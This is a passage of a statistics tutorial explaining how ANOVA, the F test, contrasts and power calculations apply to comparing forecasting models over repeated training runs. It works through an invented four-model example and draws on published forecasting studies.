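# Statistical tests for comparing forecasting models over repeated runs: ANOVA, Tukey's HSD and their assumptions

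## Forecast errors, repeated runs and the logic of a significance test

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) and Tukey's honest significant difference (HSD) test are statistical methods for comparing the averages of several groups of measurements. Ronald Fisher developed ANOVA in the 1920s, largely for agricultural field trials, and John Tukey devised his test around 1950. Forecasting researchers now use both to compare models, treating the error scores from one model's repeated trainings as a group. They test whether the models' average errors differ by more than the scatter within each group would explain.

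Suppose a researcher trains two neural networks once each on the same data to forecast electricity demand, and their errors are 1.00 and 1.02. One run each is not enough to recommend the first network, because training starts from random numbers. Training the same network again produces slightly different weights and a slightly different error. If the errors vary by about 0.05 around each network's average, a gap of 0.02 is small compared with that variation, and the second network could easily have the lower error if both were trained again.

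In published comparisons, a model's rank can change with the random start. *Monotone-Constrained Diffusion Models for Long-Horizon Production Forecasting* (2026) gives results for six models on a standard benchmark suite under three random starts. CSDI, a diffusion model, came fourth under one start and last under the other two. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, trained each of their forecasters 100 times per task, changing only the random start. On one set of electrical transformer temperature data, a neural network called iTransformer had a mean error of 0.3947, and the much simpler linear model NLinear had 0.3951. If the errors are roughly normally distributed with the scatter they measured, NLinear would have the lower error in a bit more than a third of comparisons between single runs.

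Single runs are still common. *TinyCast* (2026), which presents a small forecasting model, measures training variance with three runs of its final recipe and bases every other comparison on one run. Relying on one run is sometimes harmless. In the financial forecasts of *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026), the variance between random starts was negligible compared with the variance between models. But researchers can't know whether this is true of their own models until they repeat the training.

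### Forecasts and losses

A forecasting model takes the past values of a series, $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and predicts the next $h$ values, where $h$ is the horizon. *TSPP* (Baczek, Zhylko and colleagues, 2023) sets up the task this way and splits the data into three parts, used for fitting the model, choosing its settings and scoring it. The scoring part, called the test period, is normally the latest stretch of the series, which the model has not seen.

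A loss reduces all the forecasts in the test period to one number, and lower is better. Write $\hat{x}_t$ for the forecast of $x_t$ and $m$ for the number of forecasts. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} |x_t - \hat{x}_t|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} (x_t - \hat{x}_t)^2}.$$

MAE and RMSE are both in the units of the series, but RMSE gives more weight to large errors. Four forecasts that are off by 1, 1, 1 and 5 have an MAE of 2 and an RMSE of about 2.65, because squaring gives the one bad forecast most of the weight. The choice of metric can change which model scores better. On the electricity data of Baczek and colleagues, a transformer-based model called TFT had a lower mean MAE than N-HITS (41.72 against 42.30) but a higher mean RMSE (352.85 against 340.56). A significance test can't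 settle that disagreement, because the two metrics measure different things.

For yes/no questions the forecast is a probability, and the usual loss is the Brier score. With $p_t$ for the forecast probability of event $t$, and $o_t$ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} (p_t - o_t)^2.$$

Counting right and wrong answers would discard information. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 amount to the same yes/no prediction with very different confidence. The Brier score, where lower is better, distinguishes them. If the event happens, they score 0.2025 and 0.0025 respectively, and if it does not, they score 0.3025 and 0.9025.

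The score is also "proper", meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives this property as the standard requirement. For an event with a true chance of 70 per cent, a forecast of 0.7 has an average score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.30 for a forecast of 1.0. Overconfidence can also worsen scores in practice. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four language models how likely various cancer trials were to be completed. One, DeepSeek, answered exactly 0 or 100 per cent for 85 per cent of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from giving every trial the same base-rate probability.

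### Runs and seeds

A run is one complete training or querying of a model that yields one accuracy score. A seed is the number that starts the deterministic formula a computer uses to generate a run's "random" numbers, so using the same seed on the same software and hardware can reproduce the run exactly, with some care over the settings.

Two runs of a neural network use the same architecture, training data and settings, but start from different weights and process the training examples in a different order. They often also differ in smaller random steps such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Every weight update builds on the previous one, so small differences at the start can grow. Coakley and Gundersen cite earlier work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single weight by the smallest amount the machine can represent substantially changed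 the final model.

Which of the random choices varies seems to matter little. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a small experiment with five language-model trainings per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed and 0.0072 when only the order did. Either source alone produced most of the scatter, and the differences among the three figures mean little because five trainings give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

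A language model that gives a probability usually needs no new training, so the variation between runs comes from how it generates answers. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, the model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token using pseudo-random numbers. One different token early on can change the rest of the reasoning. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model always pick the top-scoring token, which should remove the randomness but often does not. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the same prompt can give different text depending on whether the computer processes it alone or in a batch with others. Batching can change the order in which numbers are added, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens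 scores higher. Users of a commercial service usually cannot prevent this by setting a random seed.

The resulting variation is mostly small. When Fezzi gave the models each prompt six times, the typical standard deviation of a single forecast was about 2 percentage points, but DeepSeek jumped between 0 and 100 on 21 per cent of the trials. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested a longer forecasting pipeline five times on 50 prediction-market questions and found an average standard deviation per question of about 0.04.

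Those figures describe single questions, whereas a run is one pass through the whole question set. Some of the jitter cancels in the average, so a run's score is steadier than the individual answers. The procedure for one run also has to stay fixed. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) sends each prompt three times and uses the mean of the three replies as the forecast, so a run of that procedure includes all three calls. It also found that about 96 per cent of the variance in its forecasts lay between survey observations and the rest between repeated calls. This is reassuring about consistency, but it doesn't directly show whether two models can be told apart, which requires the scatter to be small relative to the gap between them.

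### The table of scores

Let $k$ be the number of models and $n$ the number of runs per model, so there are $N = kn$ runs in total. Let $y_{ij}$ be the score of run $j$ of model $i$. All the analysis below starts from a table of these scores.

The running example has four models, A, B, C and D, with ten runs each and RMSE as the loss. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | … | Run 10 | Mean RMSE | Standard deviation |
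|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $y_{A,1}$ | $y_{A,2}$ | … | $y_{A,10}$ | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| B | $y_{B,1}$ | $y_{B,2}$ | … | $y_{B,10}$ | 1.02 | 0.05 |
| C | $y_{C,1}$ | $y_{C,2}$ | … | $y_{C,10}$ | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| D | $y_{D,1}$ | $y_{D,2}$ | … | $y_{D,10}$ | 1.09 | 0.05 |

The design is a realistic one. *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other* (2026), a study of influenza forecasting, also compares four models over ten seeds each, on the ground that a single run can give an incomplete picture of expected performance. (The researchers picked those four from a larger field using single runs, to save computing time.)

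The means in the table are sample means, $\bar{y}_i$. Each one estimates a true mean $\mu_i$, the average that model $i$ would approach over an endless series of runs. We cannot observe $\mu_i$, so we use tests to draw conclusions about it from ten runs.

### Standard deviation and standard error

The standard deviation measures how far individual runs scatter around their model's mean:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_{ij} - \bar{y}_i)^2}.$$

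In the example it is 0.05 for every model. More runs give a more precise estimate of it but do not make it smaller, because it is a property of the model and its training.

The standard error measures how far the mean of $n$ runs would scatter if someone repeated the whole set of $n$ runs:

$$\text{SE}(\bar{y}_i) = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.0158.$$

The standard error does shrink as runs are added, but slowly. Forty runs would reduce it to 0.0079, so halving it takes four times the computing. The formula also requires the runs to be independent.

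The standard deviation matters to someone who will train a model once and deploy the result, while the standard error matters to someone who wants to know which method is better on average. Baczek and colleagues, for example, trained each model 256 times on the electricity dataset. The standard deviation of the MAE was 0.714 for TFT and 0.093 for N-HITS, and the gap between their means was 0.58. If the scores were roughly normal, a single training of TFT would have a higher MAE than a single training of N-HITS about one time in five. Yet with 256 runs, the gap between the means is about 13 times its standard error, so there is no serious doubt about which average is lower. Papers write "±" before either quantity, so it is worth checking which one a table contains.

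### Testing one pair of models

Suppose the researcher chose to compare A and D before seeing any results. Their sample means differ by 0.09. The null hypothesis is that the true means are equal, $\mu_A = \mu_D$, and that the observed gap comes only from random variation between runs. Baczek and colleagues propose a test of this kind for comparing two forecasters by their expected losses.

The test divides the gap by its standard error. Both means are uncertain, so both contribute:

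$$t = \frac{\bar{y}_D - \bar{y}_A}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n + s_D^2/n}} = \frac{0.09}{0.0224} \approx 4.0.$$

The next step is to calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming that the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. For A and D, counting gaps in either direction, it is about 0.0008. If A and D had the same true mean and someone repeated the entire experiment ten thousand times, about eight of the repetitions would show a standardized gap at least this large.

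By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value falls below a threshold $\alpha$ that they set beforehand, usually 0.05. With ten runs per model and a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap between a single pair of models chosen in advance is significant at the 0.05 level if it exceeds roughly 0.047, and the gap between A and D is well above that.

The test result can still be wrong. A false positive is a significant result when the true means are equal. The threshold sets the rate of this error. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it occurs in 5 per cent of the tests in which the null hypothesis is true, and the chance of at least one false positive grows as a study tests more pairs. A false negative is a non-significant result when the true means differ. Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative, and it depends on the size of the true difference, the scatter and the number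 of runs.

If the true gap between A and D is 0.09, the test has a power of about 97 per cent with ten runs of each model, but only about 39 per cent with three, a common number in published work. If the true gap is 0.02, like the one observed between A and B, the test has only about a 14 per cent chance of finding a significant difference, even with ten runs of each model.

### What a p-value is not

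The misreadings are common, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to them.

The p-value of 0.0008 was calculated by assuming that A and D are equally good, so it is a mistake to read it as the probability that they are. That probability also depends on how plausible a difference was to begin with. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 modifications to a forecaster, of which 900 do nothing and 100 produce a true difference as large as the one between A and D. With three runs per model and a significance threshold of 0.05, it should expect about 45 false positives from the 900 and about 39 correct detections from the 100, so more than half of its significant results would be false.

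A small p-value can also accompany a very small difference. On the temperature data, the errors of iTransformer and NLinear differ by 0.0004, or about 0.1%. With 100 runs of each model, that difference is roughly 3.4 times its standard error, so it is clearly statistically significant, but it is almost certainly too small to matter to anyone choosing between them. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* summarizes the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values, which says that statistical significance is not the same as practical importance. The size of the difference therefore needs reporting alongside the p-value.

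A large p-value does not show that two models are equal. The p-value for A and B is about 0.38, but with 14 per cent power, a non-significant result is likely even if A is truly better by 0.02, so ten runs were too few to tell whether the models differ. A p-value of any size also reflects only the variation among the runs. If only the seed changed, the test cannot show whether A would also beat D on another dataset or in another year.

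The example has four models, though, and therefore six pairs. ANOVA tests whether any model differs from the others in true mean loss. If so, Tukey's test is used to find which pairs differ.

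## The one-way ANOVA F test

Statisticians call the one-way ANOVA F test an omnibus test because it compares all the models at once rather than in pairs. "One-way" means that the test groups the runs by one factor, the model that produced them.

The test compares two estimates of the variance between runs of the same model. The first is based on how much each model's runs vary around that model's mean, and the second on how much the model means differ from each other. The two estimates should roughly agree if all the models have the same true mean, but the second tends to be too large if the true means differ.

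### The model and the null hypothesis

The test assumes that each score is a sum of three parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \tau_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a level common to all the models, $\tau_i$ is how far the true mean of model $i$ lies above or below that level, so that $\mu_i = \mu + \tau_i$, and $e_{ij}$ is the random error of run $j$. *The one-way ANOVA model and assumptions*, from NIST's statistics handbook, adds the condition that the $\tau_i$ sum to zero. Without this condition, someone could add 1 to $\mu$, subtract 1 from every $\tau_i$ and describe the same data.

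In the running example, the mean of all 40 scores is 1.04, which estimates $\mu$. The estimates of $\tau_i$ are −0.04 for A, −0.02 for B, 0.01 for C and 0.05 for D. If A's first run had an RMSE of 0.97, its estimated error would be −0.03, because 0.97 = 1.04 − 0.04 − 0.03.

The null hypothesis is that every $\tau_i$ is zero:

$$H_0: \tau_1 = \tau_2 = \dots = \tau_k = 0.$$

This treats the $\tau_i$ as fixed unknown numbers, which suits a researcher who chose these four models specifically to study them. If the four were a random sample from a large population of architectures, the $\tau_i$ would be random, and the question would be whether models in that population vary. Johns Hopkins' *One-Way Analysis of Variance* covers both versions. With equal numbers of runs, both versions use the same calculation and the same reference distribution under the null hypothesis.

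### Splitting the sum of squares

Write $\bar{y}$ for the grand mean, the mean of all $N$ scores. The distance of any score from the grand mean splits into two pieces:

$$y_{ij} - \bar{y} = (\bar{y}_i - \bar{y}) + (y_{ij} - \bar{y}_i).$$

The first piece is the model's mean minus the grand mean, and the second is the run's value minus its model's mean. For A's first run, −0.07 = −0.04 + (−0.03).

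Squaring spoils this for a single run. The square of −0.07 is 0.0049, while the squares of the two pieces add up to only 0.0025. The missing 0.0024 is the cross term, twice the product of the pieces. But the cross terms cancel when summed over all the runs. Squaring both sides and adding up gives

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(y_{ij}-\bar{y})^2 = \sum_{i} n(\bar{y}_i-\bar{y})^2 + \sum_{i}\sum_{j}(y_{ij}-\bar{y}_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i}(\bar{y}_i-\bar{y})\sum_{j}(y_{ij}-\bar{y}_i).$$

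In the last term, $(\bar{y}_i - \bar{y})$ is the same for every run of model $i$, so it can move outside the sum over $j$. What remains inside is the sum of the model's deviations from its own mean. As Chen (2024), in *Theoretical Proofs Related To ANOVA*, writes it out, that sum is

$$\sum_{j}(y_{ij}-\bar{y}_i) = n\bar{y}_i - n\bar{y}_i = 0.$$

Every model contributes zero, so the cross term vanishes and

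$$\text{SST} = \text{SSB} + \text{SSW}.$$

SST is the total sum of squares, SSB is the between-model sum of squares, and SSW is the within-model sum of squares. The identity SST = SSB + SSW is algebraic, so it holds for any table of numbers, however skewed or dependent they are.

The running example gives

$$\text{SSB} = 10\left[(-0.04)^2 + (-0.02)^2 + 0.01^2 + 0.05^2\right] = 10 \times 0.0046 = 0.046.$$

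SSW follows from the standard deviations. Each model's squared deviations add up to $(n-1)s_i^2 = 9 \times 0.0025 = 0.0225$, so SSW for the four models is $4 \times 0.0225 = 0.09$. The total sum of squares is 0.136.

### Degrees of freedom and mean squares

SSB and SSW can't be compared directly because SSW adds up many more independent deviations. The test therefore divides each by its degrees of freedom, the number of deviations that are free to vary. Lecture notes from Utah State University give the rule of thumb that each estimated parameter reduces the degrees of freedom by one.

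The four deviations of the model means from the grand mean must sum to zero. If three of them are −0.04, −0.02 and 0.01, the fourth must be 0.05, so SSB has $k-1 = 3$ degrees of freedom. Within each model, the ten deviations from the model's mean also sum to zero, which leaves nine free. The four models together therefore have $k(n-1) = N-k = 36$ within-model degrees of freedom. Adding the 3 and the 36 gives the total degrees of freedom, $N-1 = 39$, which is one less than $N$ because the deviations of all 40 observations from the grand mean also sum to zero.

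Dividing gives the two mean squares:

$$\text{MSB} = \frac{\text{SSB}}{k-1} = \frac{0.046}{3} = 0.01533, \qquad \text{MSW} = \frac{\text{SSW}}{N-k} = \frac{0.09}{36} = 0.0025.$$

When every model has the same number of runs, MSW is the average of the models' variances. Here all four variances equal $0.05^2$, so MSW does too.

The sample variance of the four means is 0.0046/3, or about 0.00153. If the models were equally good, their means would differ only because of noise in the runs, and the variance of a mean of $n$ runs would be $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single run. Multiplying the variance of the means by $n = 10$ would then estimate $\sigma^2$, which is why SSB includes a factor of 10. This factor puts MSB on the same scale as MSW, so the two can be compared directly.

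### What the mean squares estimate

A short calculation shows what happens to MSB when the models are not equally good. Write $\bar{e}_i$ for the average error of model $i$'s runs and $\bar{e}$ for the average of all the errors. Because the $\tau_i$ sum to zero, the model equation gives

$$\bar{y}_i - \bar{y} = \tau_i + (\bar{e}_i - \bar{e}).$$

Now square this and take the average over endless repetitions of the experiment. The cross term drops out because the errors average zero. The squared $\tau_i$ stay, and the $k$ error terms together contribute $(k-1)\sigma^2/n$. Multiplying by $n$ and dividing by $k-1$ gives the expected mean square. The same reasoning for MSW is easier, since subtracting a model's own mean removes both $\mu$ and $\tau_i$:

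$$E[\text{MSB}] = \sigma^2 + \frac{n\sum_i \tau_i^2}{k-1}, \qquad E[\text{MSW}] = \sigma^2.$$

MSW estimates the variance between runs whether or not the models differ. MSB estimates the same variance plus a term that is zero under the null hypothesis and positive otherwise. The $\tau_i$ enter this term as squares, so any pattern of differences between the models makes it positive.

In the example, the MSW estimate of the run variance is 0.0025, so noise alone should produce an MSB of about 0.0025. The observed MSB is 0.01533, and the excess of about 0.0128 is an estimate of the part of MSB due to real differences between the models.

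The test statistic is the ratio

$$F = \frac{\text{MSB}}{\text{MSW}} = \frac{0.01533}{0.0025} \approx 6.13.$$

Under the null hypothesis, the numerator and denominator both estimate $\sigma^2$, so their ratio should be near 1. Both estimates are noisy, but MSB is much noisier because it has only three degrees of freedom. If all the models were equal, the ratio for a table of this size would average 1.06, and about 40 per cent of experiments would give a value above 1. Only a ratio well above 1 is evidence of a difference. The same true differences raise the ratio more when there are more runs, because of the factor $n$ in the expected mean square.

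### The F distribution and the p-value

To decide whether the F ratio is far enough above 1 to reject the null hypothesis, we need the ratio's full distribution under that hypothesis. Ostwald (2025), in *A One-Way ANOVA Tutorial*, derives this distribution in stages, starting from the errors, and checks each stage by simulation.

If the errors are normally distributed, then so are the scores, the model means and the deviations, because sums and differences of independent normal variables are normal. The sum of the squares of $d$ independent standard normal variables instead follows the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which has no negative values and a long right tail.

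Each model's $(n-1)s_i^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. Their sum across models, SSW/$\sigma^2$, therefore follows a chi-squared distribution with $N-k$ degrees of freedom. Chen stresses that this holds whether or not the null hypothesis is true. SSB/$\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom only if the null hypothesis is true; otherwise the $\tau_i$ inflate it.

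One more fact is needed: the two sums of squares must be independent. SSB depends only on the model means, and SSW only on the deviations around them. For normal data, a sample's mean carries no information about the scatter of the sample, so the two are independent. The F distribution is by definition the distribution of a ratio of two independent chi-squared variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom. In the ratio, the unknown $\sigma^2$ cancels:

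$$F = \frac{\text{SSB}/\left[\sigma^2(k-1)\right]}{\text{SSW}/\left[\sigma^2(N-k)\right]} \sim F(k-1,\, N-k) \quad \text{under } H_0.$$

That cancellation makes the test usable. Nobody knows the true run variance of a forecasting model, and the test doesn't require it.

For 3 and 36 degrees of freedom, the critical value at the 0.05 level is 2.87, meaning that 5 per cent of the F distribution lies above it. The observed 6.13 is well above 2.87, so the result is significant at that level. The p-value is the area under the curve to the right of 6.13, which is about 0.0018. In R, the command is `1 - pf(6.13, 3, 36)`.

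Papers and software usually set the whole calculation out in an ANOVA table:

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between models | 0.046 | 3 | 0.01533 | 6.13 | 0.0018 |
| Within models | 0.090 | 36 | 0.00250 | | |
| Total | 0.136 | 39 | | | |

In running text, the same result appears as $F(3, 36) = 6.13$, $p = 0.0018$. A reader can work out the size of the experiment from the two numbers in brackets. The first number plus 1 is the number of models, and the sum of the two plus 1 is the number of scores in the analysis. If there are far more scores than training runs, the researchers have treated something other than a run as an observation.

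### Where the assumptions enter

According to NIST, the F test assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance. The derivation uses each assumption differently, so the consequences depend on which one is violated.

When runs are independent, the mean of $n$ runs has variance $\sigma^2/n$. If the runs of one model tend to err in the same direction, their mean varies more than that, and MSB is too large even when the models are equally good.

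The equal-variance assumption means that every model has the same variance $\sigma^2$. In Chen's proof, this turns the separate $\sigma_i^2$ into a common factor that cancels from the ratio of MSB to MSW. If the variances differed but every model had the same number of runs, MSB and MSW would still have the same expected value under the null hypothesis, but their ratio would no longer follow the F distribution exactly.

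The expected mean squares do not depend on normality, so equal models should produce a ratio near 1 even if the errors are skewed. Normality is needed for the chi-squared distributions and the independence of SSB from SSW. The critical value of 2.87 and the p-value of 0.0018 rely on both, so they are exact only for normal errors.

### Two models: F is t squared

With only two models, the F test reduces to the t test of the previous section. Let $d$ be the gap between the two means. The grand mean lies halfway between them, so each mean is $d/2$ away from it and

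$$\text{MSB} = \frac{n\left[(d/2)^2 + (d/2)^2\right]}{1} = \frac{nd^2}{2}, \qquad \text{MSW} = \frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{2}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives

$$F = \frac{nd^2}{s_1^2+s_2^2} = \left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n+s_2^2/n}}\right)^2 = t^2.$$

For A and D alone, MSB is 0.0405 and $F$ is 16.2, which is the square of the earlier t statistic, 4.02. The p-value is again 0.0008. Squaring removes the sign of the gap, so the F test detects differences in either direction even though it rejects only for large values of $F$.

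### Fisher's 1925 book

Fisher (1925) pointed out the equivalence with the t test in chapter 7 of *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, the book that made the analysis of variance widely known. He described the new method as an extension of the t test to more than two means.

Fisher had developed the method at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. According to the University of Southampton's *A Guide to R. A. Fisher*, the station hired him temporarily in 1919 to see whether a statistician could do anything with the data it had accumulated. One of the chapter's examples is a potato trial at Rothamsted with twelve varieties on three patches of land each, the same statistical layout as twelve forecasting models with three runs each. The sum of squares between varieties was 43.638 on 11 degrees of freedom, and the sum of squares between patches of the same variety was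 17.440 on 24. The ratio of the mean squares is 5.46, and Fisher judged the effect of variety "very significant".

In another example, Fisher used bacteria counts from a soil sample split into four parts, with seven plates grown from each, to test whether the four sets of counts agreed. The counts varied more within sets than between them, so the ratio was below 1, at about 0.52. He concluded that all 28 counts could have come from one homogeneous group.

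In the book, Fisher worked with $z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln F$, half the natural logarithm of the ratio, rather than with either ratio directly, and printed critical values of $z$ for the 0.05 level only. On his scale, the running example has $z = 0.91$ against a critical value of 0.53. The American statistician George Snedecor later tabulated the ratio itself (in 1934, according to ProofWiki's *F-Distribution*) and named it F in Fisher's honour. A historical note quoted in Giles (2012) reports that Fisher disliked the letter and saw no advantage in tabulating the ratio, but users of the test have adopted Snedecor's version.

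### What a rejection means

An F of 6.13 is good evidence that the four true means are not all equal, but it does not show that A, which has the lowest sample mean, is the best model. Running the test again on A, B and C alone gives $F(2, 27) = 2.53$, below the critical value of 3.35. The data are therefore compatible with A, B and C being equally good and D being worse.

What a rejection does establish is easiest to state with contrasts. NIST's *Scheffe's method* defines a contrast as a weighted sum of the true means,

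$$C = \sum_i c_i\mu_i, \qquad \sum_i c_i = 0.$$

The difference between the means of D and A is a contrast, with weights of 1 and −1 on those two models and zero on the others. The average of C and D minus the average of A and B is also a contrast. Every contrast of the true means is zero exactly when those means are all equal, so rejecting the null hypothesis means concluding that at least one contrast is not zero. The F test does not identify which one.

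The contrast responsible may involve more than two models. Henry Scheffé's test for contrasts divides the square of an estimated contrast by its estimated variance. The contrast is significant if the result exceeds $k-1$ times the critical value of F, which here is 3 × 2.87, or about 8.6. University of Toronto's *Analysis of variance methods for a one-factor completely randomized design* (2014) explains that at least one contrast is significant under Scheffé's test if and only if the F test rejects.

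In the running example, the gap between A and D gives 16.2, well above the threshold. If A and B had both averaged 1.00 and C and D 1.05, with the same scatter, $F(3, 36)$ would be 3.33, which is significant. Comparing either of the better models with either of the worse ones would give only 5.0, below the threshold. Comparing the average of the better two with the average of the worse two would give 10.0, above the threshold, because each side draws on twenty runs. The researcher could then conclude that the two groups differ, but could not use this test to identify any pair of models that differs.

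A non-significant F supports an even weaker conclusion. Ostwald analyses an invented biological dataset with four treatments and ten measurements per treatment, the same shape as the running example. The result is $F(3, 36) = 0.49$ with a p-value of 0.69, and Ostwald writes that the treatments obviously make no difference to the averages. The test can't establish that. The second and third treatments averaged 4.32 and 5.40, a gap of 1.08. For that pair alone, a t test at the 0.05 level using the pooled variance would not reject any true gap between about −0.8 and 2.9. The measurements are consistent with no difference, but also with one of more than half the overall average of 4.93.

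## How the number of runs and the number of models change F

The F of 6.13 in the running example reflects how far apart the four models are, but it also depends on how many runs and how many models the researcher included. If model $i$ has $n_i$ runs, the full formula is

$$F = \frac{\sum_i n_i(\bar{y}_i-\bar{y})^2/(k-1)}{\sum_i (n_i-1)s_i^2/(N-k)}.$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the mean of all $N$ scores, so a model with more runs has more weight in it. When every model has $n$ runs, the formula simplifies to

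$$F = \frac{n\,s_{\bar{y}}^2}{\text{MSW}}, \qquad s_{\bar{y}}^2 = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_i(\bar{y}_i-\bar{y})^2,$$

where $s_{\bar{y}}^2$ is the variance of the model means. In the example it is 0.00153, so $F = 10 \times 0.00153/0.0025 = 6.13$.

### More runs per model

If the means and standard deviations in the example stayed the same, F would be $0.613n$. With three runs per model, F would be 1.84, below the critical value of 4.07 for 3 and 8 degrees of freedom ($p = 0.22$). Six runs would be just enough to reject the null hypothesis, with an F of 3.68 against a critical value of 3.10. With 100 runs, F would be 61.3. The same four means and standard deviations can therefore lead to different test results, depending on the number of runs.

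Adding runs lowers the critical value because MSW becomes a more precise estimate of the run variance, but most of the effect on the test comes from the factor $n$ in F. If the models are equally good, F stays around 1 because $s_{\bar{y}}^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, which offsets that factor.

### More models

The number of models, $k$, affects both the divisor $k-1$ in the numerator of F and the degrees of freedom that set the critical value.

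Suppose the researcher adds eight models to A, B, C and D, and each new model has ten runs, a mean RMSE of 1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The grand mean is still 1.04, so SSB remains 0.046. But its divisor rises from 3 to 11, and F falls from 6.13 to 1.67. The critical value also falls, from 2.87 to 1.88, but F is now below it. The test therefore no longer rejects the null hypothesis ($p \approx 0.09$), although the scores of A and D have not changed.

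The stricter standard is justified because a gap of a given size is weaker evidence of a real difference when more models are compared. If all the true means were equal, the best and worst sample means would still differ by about 0.033 on average with four models and by about 0.052 with twelve.

The example exaggerates the effect, because eight real models with the same true mean would have different sample means. Their scatter would typically add about 0.018 to SSB, giving an F of about 2.3. Still, the F test is a poor way to find one difference among many similar models. A researcher who had chosen in advance to compare A with D would get a t statistic of 4.02 in either table, and Tukey's test also finds a significant difference between them in the twelve-model case. Jan and Shieh (2019) make the general point in *Optimal contrast analysis with heterogeneous variances and budget concerns*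 that contrasts can detect specific patterns of differences that an omnibus test cannot.

Adding one very bad model, by contrast, can raise F sharply. A, B and C alone gave a non-significant F of 2.53. With a fourth model that has a mean of 1.50 and the same scatter, $F(3, 36)$ is 229. The p-value is tiny, but it shows only that the new model is bad, and the evidence about A, B and C has hardly changed. Including a weak baseline can therefore produce a significant F even when the competitive models are indistinguishable.

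### The noncentral F distribution and power

The chance of detecting a real difference depends on how the ratio is distributed when the true means differ. That distribution is the noncentral F. MSW behaves as before. SSB$/\sigma^2$ becomes a sum of squares of normal variables whose means are not all zero, so it tends to be larger. How much larger depends on a single number, the noncentrality parameter:

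$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_i n_i(\mu_i-\bar{\mu})^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the true means, weighted by run counts. When $\lambda = 0$, the distribution is the ordinary F. An ecology paper, *A statistical test and sample size recommendations for comparing community composition*, uses this form to plan sample sizes, and the same calculation works for forecasting models.

Cohen's $f$, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, expresses the differences without the number of runs. It is the standard deviation of the true means divided by the standard deviation of the runs:

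$$f = \frac{\sigma_m}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma_m = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar{\mu})^2}.$$

With equal run counts, $\lambda = Nf^2$. If the true means in the example were 1.00, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.09, $\sigma_m$ would be 0.034 and $f$ would be 0.68. Cohen's conventional values for small, medium and large effects are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, so the effect would count as large. These labels come from behavioural research, though, and a forecaster can't use them to judge whether an improvement is worth having.

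Power is the area of the noncentral F distribution above the critical value. For seven runs per model, the critical value is 3.01 and $\lambda$ is $28 \times 0.46 = 12.88$. In R, `1 - pf(3.01, 3, 24, ncp = 12.88)` gives 0.80. Repeating the calculation for other run counts gives:

| Runs per model | Total runs | $\lambda$ | Critical value | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 5.5 | 4.07 | 31% |
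| 5 | 20 | 9.2 | 3.24 | 60% |
| 6 | 24 | 11.0 | 3.10 | 72% |
| 7 | 28 | 12.9 | 3.01 | 80% |
| 10 | 40 | 18.4 | 2.87 | 94% |

Seven runs per model would therefore reach the usual target of 80 per cent power. That number is optimistic if $f$ was estimated from sample means, because noise spreads them further apart than the true means. Subtracting the part of MSB that noise would explain lowers the estimate of $f$ to 0.62, and nine runs per model are then needed.

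It is usually better to plan around the smallest difference that would matter. To detect a gap of 0.02 between the best and worst of four models, with the other two halfway between, a researcher using the F test needs nearly 140 runs per model, or about 550 in all. A t test on that one pair, chosen in advance, needs about 100 runs of each model.

The number of models also affects power. In the twelve-model table $\lambda$ is still 18.4, but the eight added models are middling and lower $f$ from 0.68 to 0.39, and the power with ten runs each falls from 94 to 80 per cent. Published sample-size tables can give the impression that extra models make an experiment easier, because they hold $f$ fixed and so assume that the added groups are as spread out as the original ones. For 80 per cent power at an $f$ of 0.40, *The experimental design of postmortem studies* gives totals of 76 observations for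 four groups and 110 for ten, or 19 and 11 per group.

### Estimating the run variance from a pilot

These calculations all assume that the run standard deviation is 0.05. In practice, a researcher has to estimate it from a pilot, a small set of runs made before the main experiment, and a variance estimated from only a few runs is unreliable.

Suppose the runs of one model have a sample standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are normal, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true value is:

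| Pilot | Degrees of freedom | Interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 runs of one model | 2 | 0.026 to 0.31 |
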